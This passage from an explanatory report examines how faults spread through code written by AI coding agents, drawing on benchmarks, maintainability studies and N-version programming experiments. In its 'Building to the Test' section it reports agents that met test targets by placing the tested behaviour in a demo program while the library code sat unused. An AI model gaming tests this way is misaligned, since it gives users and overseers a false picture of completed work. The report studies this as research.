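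The isolated score avoids this problem, and it also fell, with the study's figures implying a drop from about 26% at the first checkpoint to about 7% at the last. Part of the drop may come from crashed runs, which scored zero on every remaining checkpoint. Later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves, because each new feature has to work with more existing ones. *EvoWeb* (2026) gave agents 320 successive requests for 32 web applications and found that they were less accurate on later requests with more dependencies on earlier ones. The agents had more trouble combining features from different requests than building a new feature or preserving an old one.

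Erosion by itself barely predicts failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. Line count was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.212, but programs are longer at later checkpoints, so this doesn't show that length causes failures.

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could stop a run before a late checkpoint, replace the agent's code with a clean program that passes all the earlier tests, and give the same agent the same task. If the agent did much better, the inherited code would be the cause, and if it did no better, the task itself would be hard. Orlanski and colleagues did not try this, but others have made similar comparisons using existing software.

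*SWE-Milestone* (2026) had agents make a series of changes, either building on their own earlier work or starting each change from the official version of the code. *Agentic Software* (2026) cites an earlier version of that study, in which scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous work. The drop may reflect both faulty code and features the agent never finished, so it doesn't show what in the inherited code caused it.

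### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, came closest to the replacement test. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own, with the same task, agent and hidden tests each time. With five coding systems and two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), this gave 1,996 pairs of results.

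Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the later gaps. The researchers then divided the pairs of runs by whether the agent's code already failed tests from earlier changes.

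| Agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | New and earlier tests all pass, from developers' code | New and earlier tests all pass, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Over 90% of the shortfall in new tasks comes from code that was already failing. Agents almost never repaired these failures, which is understandable because nobody had told them about the failures or shown them the tests. In 28% of these cases, the next session inherited a missing feature rather than a wrong calculation, because the agent had made no valid change at the previous step.

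One sequence of tasks shows how a fault can spread within a program. The agent first had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from text. Its function split the text into lines but dropped the line-ending characters, which made the hidden tests fail. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text as well. The agent found its earlier function, copied the method, and failed for the same reason. When it started the second task from the developers' code instead, it copied their method and passed.

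Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. They conclude that agents leave behind unrepaired failures, not code that is harder to extend. This conclusion goes a little further than the data, because the 95% confidence interval for the new task alone runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points. Code that passes its tests could still be modestly harder to extend. The sequences are also short, and the typical developer's change was only 17 lines, which leaves little room for the gradual decay that Orlanski and colleagues measured over as many as eight checkpoints.

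### Code that passes its tests

An earlier study did find such a disadvantage. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the contents of working functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the replacements that passed the tests of the original behaviour. An agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting from either the rewritten functions or the human originals.

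Agents did worse on the rewritten code than on the human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). When agents succeeded with only one of the two versions, it was the human-written one 64% of the time.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. A 4-point drop is at the edge of Pan and colleagues' interval. Patel and colleagues also made the agent rewrite functions connected with the next task, whereas more than a quarter of the later tasks in Pan and colleagues' study were unrelated to the earlier changes. Patel and colleagues also used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which may have written worse code or been worse at working with it.

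Changes in how a function checked its inputs or handled errors were a better guide to which tasks failed on agent-written code than standard measures of complexity, which did not explain the failures. For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests, but their interface contracts differ, and code written later may rely on the difference. When the rewritten code differed in this way, the odds that a task succeeded only with the human version were 1.83 times as high. Even so, an AI judge could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, and most of the rest have no known cause.

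Untidy code seems to matter less than code that behaves differently. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six repositories, with the same behaviour in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. On the clean code, it read about 7% less text and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

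Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the software they used to measure cleanliness. The company would presumably have liked to find that clean code leads to more correct results, so the lack of a difference is more convincing. But over 90% of tests passed on both versions, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The study also covers only single tasks, so it can't show whether messy code causes trouble after many changes.

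Together, these experiments suggest that one step harms the next mainly through faulty behaviour. An agent inherits a wrong result, a missing feature or an undocumented difference in how a function treats its inputs, and builds on it. Long functions and duplicated lines mostly raise the cost of the work. In Orlanski and colleagues' study, the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a program to the end, although harder tasks probably account for part of the increase.

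### Cursor in open-source projects

Real projects continue for years, far longer than the few steps of a laboratory test. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users often save with their code. It compared how they changed with changes in a control group of 1,380 projects that had developed similarly but showed no sign of using Cursor.

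| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not statistically significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not statistically significant) |
| Total code complexity | +42% |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Project growth alone is unlikely to explain the increase in warnings and complexity, because the researchers adjusted for the number of lines of code. A further analysis suggests that projects with more warnings and complexity added code more slowly afterwards.

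This is the best evidence that the problem exists outside benchmarks, but it concerns code quality, not whether the code produces correct results. He and colleagues could not tell which lines the agent had written or how much each project used it. Teams that adopted Cursor may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed, and some projects in the control group probably used other AI tools. The study also covers early agents. Cursor's agent features appeared only in November 2024, and coding agents are now much more capable.

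### Repair or replace

Claude Code, which Claude has mostly written, shows that a large program can stay in use while agents keep extending it, at least when engineers supervise the work. It doesn't show how machine authorship affected the program, because there is no human-written version to compare it with.

If inherited faults are the main problem, one remedy is to rewrite the old code instead of extending it. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests this on part of Proof, a document editor whose live collaboration system crashed repeatedly after its launch. The task is to rebuild that system from first principles. Two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. Although this is one task on one codebase, the improvement is large enough to make rewriting a realistic alternative to repair. But a rewrite can drop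 a correction that is still needed, as happened when Anthropic replaced the code that chooses Claude's tokens.

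## How good are the libraries that agents write for other agents?

A library has to serve callers whose tasks its author may not foresee, whereas an agent extending its own program can arrange the code to suit its next task. Early research on agents that write code for reuse dealt mostly with single functions. In September 2026, a benchmark tested whole libraries that one agent had written for other agents.

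### Agents that make their own tools

In this research, a tool is usually a function that a model can call during a task. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had an expensive model, GPT-4, write tools for a cheaper one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 was given three solved examples of a task, wrote a Python function for it and tested the function on three more examples. The cheaper model only had to turn each new question into a call to that function. Its accuracy at finding a meeting time that suits everyone rose from 19% to 100%.

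Three tests are a weak check, since a function that is wrong for 10% of inputs will pass three random tests 73% of the time. GPT-4 could correct only the call in a failed test, not the function. When GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to write the tools instead, it failed every attempt on three of the six tasks, mainly because its functions were not general enough.

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether each program has achieved its goal. If it has, the system stores the program for later skills to call. Without this judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The judge sometimes missed a success, for example by failing to count a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake only wastes an attempt, but accepting a bad skill could harm every later skill that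 calls it. One success also doesn't show that a skill will work elsewhere in the game.

*ReGAL* (2024) keeps checking helper functions after storing them in a library. GPT-3.5 rewrites working programs to use these shared helpers, and the system compares the results with those of the originals. A helper for drawing triangles might, for example, have a small size fixed in its code and fail on medium triangles. The system periodically prompts the model to correct such helpers and deletes those that still fail most of their tests. Without the deletions, a small model's accuracy fell from 77% to 66% on questions about dates and from 34% to 25% on Minecraft crafting problems. This is fairly direct evidence that bad helpers left in the library harm later programs.

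Other early systems stored tools but hardly used them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for solving mathematics problems. One had learned more than 20,000 lemmas (small proved results), but only one lemma appeared word for word in two of the published solutions. The other reused its own functions successfully three times in 3,201 questions. Preventing reuse made little difference to the first system's success and usually improved the second's accuracy. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also found no direct reuse of lemmas in the first system. The problems may have had too little in common for the tools to be reused. A fault in one of these tools could hardly have spread, because almost nothing called it.

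### Tools that fail on new inputs

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested the stored tools themselves. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sessions of 11 related tasks, such as decoding records in an unfamiliar binary format. They then ran each of the 222 tools the model had written on 10 to 22 new inputs. Of these, 215 (96.8%) failed every test of correctness. Hand-written versions passed all the tests, so the tests were not impossible.

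The sessions had not revealed the problem because the checks covered only the answers to the tasks. A function that fits one example can give wrong answers for everything else. The same thing happened with a larger model, Claude Sonnet. One of its decoders failed every new test of correctness, although the session that produced it scored 0.95 out of 1 for completed tasks.

The 96.8% probably overstates how often a current agent's tools are wrong. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models, and it chose the format of each tool's output, so some tools may have returned the right information in a format the tests did not accept. One of Sonnet's zero-scoring tools uses Python's own module to compute a standard message authentication code (a short value, made with a secret key, used to check that a message has not been altered). It is hard for such a tool to fail on every input for any reason other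 than its output format.

The experiment also doesn't show that reusing the faulty tools made later tasks fail. Under the simplest procedure for creating tools, agents succeeded in 18 of the 54 cases in which they reused an existing tool. Agents that could use only the tools supplied at the start succeeded in 9 of 27 cases, which is also a third.

### How LibraryDesignBench works

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark that scores a library by the programs that other agents write with it. Orlanski also led the SlopCodeBench study. The benchmark has 15 design tasks (six in Python, five in Rust, three in Haskell and one in TypeScript), each corresponding to an established library that people wrote, such as pandas, which handles tables of data.

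The designer receives a list of capabilities and two or three example uses. It has four hours and no internet access, and it decides what functions to provide and how callers should use them. Three cheaper models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then use the finished library to solve programming problems. There are 242 problems in all, and each designer writes three libraries per task, so its score is based on 2,178 programs.

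In one task, the designer writes a Rust library for reading the commands and options that users type. One of the 13 problems for this library calls for a program that accepts four spellings of the same option and rejects any command that doesn't contain exactly one option from a certain group. The instructions tell the models to let the library do as much of this work as possible.

Each program's score is

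q² × ρ

where q is the share of tests it passes and ρ is its simplicity. To calculate ρ, the benchmark compares the program with an expert solution that uses the human-written library. It divides the expert's figure by the program's on four measures, caps each ratio at 1 and takes the average. For example:

| Measure | Expert's solution | Agent's program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
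| Cyclomatic complexity (number of decisions) | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Cognitive complexity (nested decisions count more) | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Halstead volume (amount and variety of symbols) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |

The average ratio is 0.6. If the program passes 90% of its tests, it scores 0.9² × 0.6 = 0.486, or 48.6 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. Squaring q, the share of tests passed, gives correctness more weight. A program as compact as the expert's that passes 80% of its tests scores 64, while one that is 50% larger but passes every test scores 67. A library fault that the tests don't detect doesn't affect the score.

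### Shorter programs, but no fewer failures

The table shows some of the results, with the human-written (production) libraries and programs written without a library for comparison.

| Library's author | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 |
| People (production libraries) | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 |
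| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.5 | 85.2% | 51.6 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 |

Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written production libraries. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they cover only repeated runs of the same 15 tasks, so other tasks could produce a different ranking. The agents also had an advantage because they designed their libraries for a known list of capabilities and saw 12% to 19% of the scored problems in advance, whereas people wrote the production libraries for much wider use. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents' designs largely reproduced those of the production libraries.

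The choice of library made little difference to correctness. Programs passed 84.1% to 86.6% of their tests with agent-written libraries and 86.4% with none. In the older studies of human software, unchanged reused code had far fewer errors than new code. Here, a good library made each program much shorter but prevented few failures. Library faults probably did not cause most of the failures, because programs built on the production libraries also failed 14.6% of their tests. Users have had years to find the faults in those libraries.

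An average pass rate can't show whether programs that share a library fail together. Orlanski and colleagues account for that possibility in their uncertainty estimates by treating each library and all the programs built on it as one observation. But they don't report how often programs with the same library failed on the same feature.

The agents also spent more with Opus 5.5's libraries, an average of $0.17 per problem compared with $0.10 without a library, presumably in part because they had to read the library first. In Haskell, having no library gave a better score than having an agent-written one in about 70% of comparisons.

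### Why the programs failed their tests

The researchers also examined why programs failed. They sampled 810 programs that passed some of their tests but not all, and that were longer than the expert solutions. The sample covers libraries by six designers. For each program, a GPT-5.6 Luna agent identified the smallest change to the library that would have prevented the failure. Grouping its detailed categories gives these main causes:

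| Main cause of the failed test | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the right routine but lacked a fact needed to use it correctly | 188 | 23.2% |
| The agent overlooked a suitable routine or chose the wrong one | 159 | 19.6% |
| The library had no routine for the operation | 131 | 16.2% |
| The library returned a wrong result for a valid input | 123 | 15.2% |
| The routine had a fixed behaviour, such as its rounding, that the program needed to change | 104 | 12.8% |
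| Other | 105 | 13.0% |

The 15.2% figure is the closest available measure of how often a fault in an agent-written library causes a failure in a program built on it. It varies by designer, from 7% for GPT-6 Astra to 24% for Grok 4.6, with Opus 5.5 at 13%.

This estimate is rough. The auditing agent judged each program once, and no person checked its judgements. Its instructions also made it attribute every failure to the library, even when the mistake was in the calling agent's own logic, which may inflate some of the other categories. The sample leaves out programs that failed every test, so it could miss the worst library faults. It also leaves out programs that passed every test, including any with wrong results that the tests did not detect.

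In the largest category, interface contract failures, the agent didn't know about a required setting, a default or a condition the input had to meet, just as the author of the accounting library had to guess how the half-cent helper rounds. Together with fixed behaviour, these gaps account for more than twice as many failures as wrong results do. A developer who tests only whether each routine returns what its author intended would miss these gaps.

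Orlanski and colleagues also tried to improve the designs. They told GPT-6 Astra that only agents would use the library, and told it to write example programs first and have other agents try the result. This raised its score from 44.1 to 46.4, almost entirely because the programs became simpler. By the researchers' breakdown, changes in correctness slightly lowered the score. The instructions also told Astra to handle validation, ordering and unusual cases inside the library. This makes each program shorter but moves more decisions into code that every program shares, so a wrong decision there affects all of them.

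### Agents that rewrite what they already have

The audit also looked at why the programs were longer than the expert solutions. Missing capabilities accounted for 14% of cases, while routines that were too rigid or took too much code to use accounted for 64%. A separate analysis of 180 programs covered 13,562 lines in which agents had rebuilt something themselves. About 41% of these lines duplicated features that the library already contained but that were hard to find or didn't work properly. Writing a replacement was sensible when the existing feature didn't work.

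Agents rewrite features of well-known libraries too. When the researchers' only instructions to GPT-5.6 Luna were to use a production library and write little code, it never opened the library's files in 24% of its attempts. When it did look, it mostly searched for names it already knew. One problem needed a search program that matches different forms of a word. At a low effort setting, Luna looked for this feature in the library but cut off the search results after 100 lines and concluded that the feature didn't exist. It scored 0, while all six attempts at higher effort used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96. Agents can't rely on remembered names when another agent has just written the library, so clear documentation matters even more there. In the *ReGAL* experiments, agents rarely used the helpers unless they were first prompted to think about which ones might be relevant.

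Agents don't always call the functions they find. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of five tasks in real Python projects. Each task after the first needed functions the agent had written earlier, and the instructions listed them. The agents read nearly all of these functions, but the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1% by the fifth task. By then, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one rewritten function, up from 13.8% after the first task. The share of tests passed barely changed.

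Because the measure is cumulative, the rise from 13.8% to 50.8% doesn't mean that agents rewrote more code as they went along. A constant 13.8% chance of a rewrite at each task would produce 52% after five tasks. The fall in direct calls is better evidence that the agents' behaviour changed.

Rewriting limits how far a single fault can spread. If ten programs round amounts of money, and seven call the half-cent helper while three contain their own rounding code, the helper's fault reaches seven programs instead of ten. But someone has to check four pieces of rounding code, and repairing the helper corrects only seven programs. The other three may contain the same mistake, especially if an agent read the helper before writing its own version. In Pan and colleagues' study, an agent copied the method of its earlier function, including the dropped line endings. Once the helper is repaired, programs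 that exchange data may also round differently, much as the Patriot's software combined a corrected time with an uncorrected one.

A fault in lower-level code can also affect both a function and its rewrite. Ma and colleagues count a function as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the original calls, so the two versions share most of their lower-level code.

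An agent's program can pass its tests without using the library code it was meant to rely on. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library. When the agents could run the 222 tests as they worked, they passed at least 221 in 11 of 12 runs. In seven of those 11, however, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration program, and the corresponding library code was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused column-resizing code in one library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Disabling the resizing code in a library that the demonstration did use made 12 of the 29 fail. In Voas's terms, the tests never executed the unused code, so they could not have exposed a fault in it. Such a fault would appear only when another program called the code.

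### Following a small bias up the layers

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that introduces a small bias into an agent-written library and tracks it through further layers written by other agents. Each program in LibraryDesignBench is built on one agent-written library, and the tests record passes and failures, not the size of an error.

In the closest experiments, researchers plant faults in an agent's use of tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one that gives a tool a wrong but valid input and compares the outcome with a clean run of the same task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which agents noticed faulty tools mainly when an explicit error message appeared. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions of the same models. These results suggest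 that agents would often miss a slightly biased routine, because it returns a plausible number and no error message. An agent writing a program may do better, because it can test a routine before relying on it.

An experiment on layered libraries could start with a currency conversion routine in two versions, one correct and one whose results are slightly too high. Agents would write the layers above it from fixed specifications, ending with a program whose correct output the researchers know. The researchers could vary three factors:

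| Factor | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Layers above the routine | 1, 3 or 5 |
| Size of the bias | 0.0001%, 0.01% or 1% |
| Instructions to the agents | Test the routine before using it, or no mention of testing |

This gives 18 combinations. Each would need a comparison with the correct routine to show how much error comes from the agents' own mistakes. A version with random errors of the same size would show whether noise cancels as it passes up through the layers.

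In half of the trials, agents would build on the correct routine, and the researchers would swap in the biased one after the agents had finished. In the other half, agents would build on the biased routine from the start, so they could notice the bias, write their own version or compensate for it. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the code's arithmetic on the error from the effect of the agents' decisions.

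The main measurement would be the relative error at the top divided by the planted bias. A bias of 0.01% should grow to about 0.32% after five layers that each double it, but shrink to about 0.0003% after five that each halve it. The researchers would also have to measure each layer's condition number, by changing its input slightly and measuring the change in its output, to separate the effect of depth from that of the calculation.

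They should also record how the agents tested the routine. A test can detect the bias only if its tolerance is smaller than the bias and its expected result comes from an independent source. If an agent runs the biased routine and saves the output as the expected result, the test will pass, then fail when someone repairs the routine.

After measuring the error, the researchers could replace the biased routine with the correct one and rerun each program. If an error then appeared in the opposite direction, a higher layer must have compensated for the bias, as the accounting library did for the missing half-cents.

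Part of this experiment could use existing agent-written code. Several LibraryDesignBench tasks involve numerical work, including array calculations, physics and traffic simulation. Researchers could add a small bias to the library from one of these tasks and rerun the programs that agents have already written with it, though this would cover only one layer.

The deeper stacks would cost more, but not a prohibitive amount. Opus 5.5's libraries cost an average of $9.62 each to write, so a stack of five would cost about $48. If agents were told to test the routine in 80 stacks and not in another 80, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 40% in the share of agents that notice the bias. The 160 stacks would cost about $7,700.

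## Do machine-written programs fail in the same places?

One way to find a fault in a routine is to have a second programmer write it again and compare the results. Suppose the original routine converts amounts to whole cents by dropping the fraction. If the second version rounds to the nearest cent, the two will return $1.64 and $1.65 for the same sales tax, which exposes the fault. If the second version also drops the fraction, both return $1.64 and the comparison misses the fault. A test will miss it too if the tester expects $1.64. Agreement among the three brain-imaging packages was misleading because they all relied on the same assumption about noise.

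N-version programming applies this idea to programs in use. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs. Extra versions used to be expensive, but a coding agent can write one in minutes. The value of these extra versions depends on whether their failures are independent.

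### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with the others. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

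Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

One of these faults was numerical. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and cosines barely change for angles near zero. An angle of 0.01 radians differs from zero by 0.01, while its cosine differs from 1 by only 0.00005. Other students forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37,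 and the first program also failed on all 37.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had followed no proper development method, tested too little and worked on too small a problem. In UCLA's own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't measure joint failures, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also found no sign that UCLA had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did run such a test, using 20 programs and methods close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. This answers the main objection, but the strength of the effect in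 large professional systems is less clear, since the students' programs had at most about 1,000 lines.

Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, a vote would have failed about 640 times less often than a single program, based on their individual failure counts.

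### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on it. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance of a joint failure on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

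E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the squared average. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain that if one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

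Suppose programs fail half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%. Independence predicts that two will fail together on 0.01² = 0.01% of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.5² × 0.02 = 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. In every row of this table, a single program fails on 1% of inputs:

| Share of inputs that are difficult | Chance that a program fails on them | Two programs both fail | A vote among three fails |
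|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.80% | 1.12% |

Voting doesn't improve the result on difficult inputs if half of all programs fail on them, and it makes the result worse if most fail, because the majority outvotes the correct ones.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programmers who work in different ways and may find different inputs difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If programs written with one method fail half the time on 2% of inputs, and programs written with another fail half the time on a different 2%, the two kinds never fail together. If the two methods share half of their difficult inputs, the programs fail together on 0.25% of all inputs. In principle, programs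 written with different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent programs would, but developers rarely know in advance which inputs each method makes difficult.

### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with a total of 23 models. Each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

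Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students', but it depends heavily on which programs are included. It is 17 for the Python programs alone and 155 for the Pascal programs alone, so the lower ratio doesn't show that agents' programs fail more independently than students' programs.

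One mistake in geometry seems to have caused nearly all the joint failures. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Those 18 included programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

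Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The condition about the circle seems hard rather than ambiguous. Agents may also have learned the same shortcut from published code, since the specification has been public for 40 years.

The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch this mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. On those 419 inputs, a vote among three programs only reduced the error rate from 38% for a single program to 31%.

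Over all inputs, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful strategy. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Comparing programs during development looks more promising than voting. If a developer picks two of the 48 programs at random and at least one has the circle fault, there is a 78% chance that only one does. The two programs will then disagree on those 419 inputs, so the developer will know where to look. In the other 22% of cases, both programs have the fault and agree on the wrong answer. The comparison also needs more than 200 random inputs, because that many would usually not reveal the disagreement.

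These results come from one small programming problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

In a broader experiment, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

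The remaining programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would by chance, especially on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed values. On average, a single program had an 88% chance of being completely correct, and a vote among five had a 91% chance. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, which implies that a vote among independent programs would have had about a 95% chance.

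To see which kind of variety helps most, Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of three programs that had something in common with groups that didn't:

| What the three programs share or vary | Share of the possible gain when it is the same | Share of the possible gain when it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most for all 12 models. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

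However, the most reliable combination of models was right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS, the best single model. Choosing a better model can therefore matter more than adding versions, but a developer needs reliable tests to know which model is better. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the programs written with Codex failed on any of the million inputs, but the 200 acceptance tests couldn't have distinguished them from the others because all 48 programs passed.

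Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Comparing the programs can expose some of these mistakes because the programs fail on different inputs. But the variety of failures also makes the programs look more independent than they are.

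Several of the 12 models were small or already old in 2026, and all the tasks were short and precisely specified. The researchers argue that vaguer requirements would make failures even less independent, but they didn't test this. It is plausible if models fill gaps in the requirements with the same guesses.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

Two programs that fail on the same input may still return different wrong results. Comparing the results will then reveal that something is wrong, though not which program to trust. Identical wrong results are more dangerous because the comparison won't detect them.

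In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using data from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

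A later test on a specialized subject found even more agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, which can happen when most of the models make the same mistake.

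These results seem to conflict with those of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted identical answers to questions that both models got wrong. As models improve, the questions they still miss may increasingly be ones with a tempting wrong option. Nogueira and colleagues counted cases where models failed the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed, and the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. Neither result shows how often two of today's best models would put the same fault in a library.

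### Tests by the author of the code

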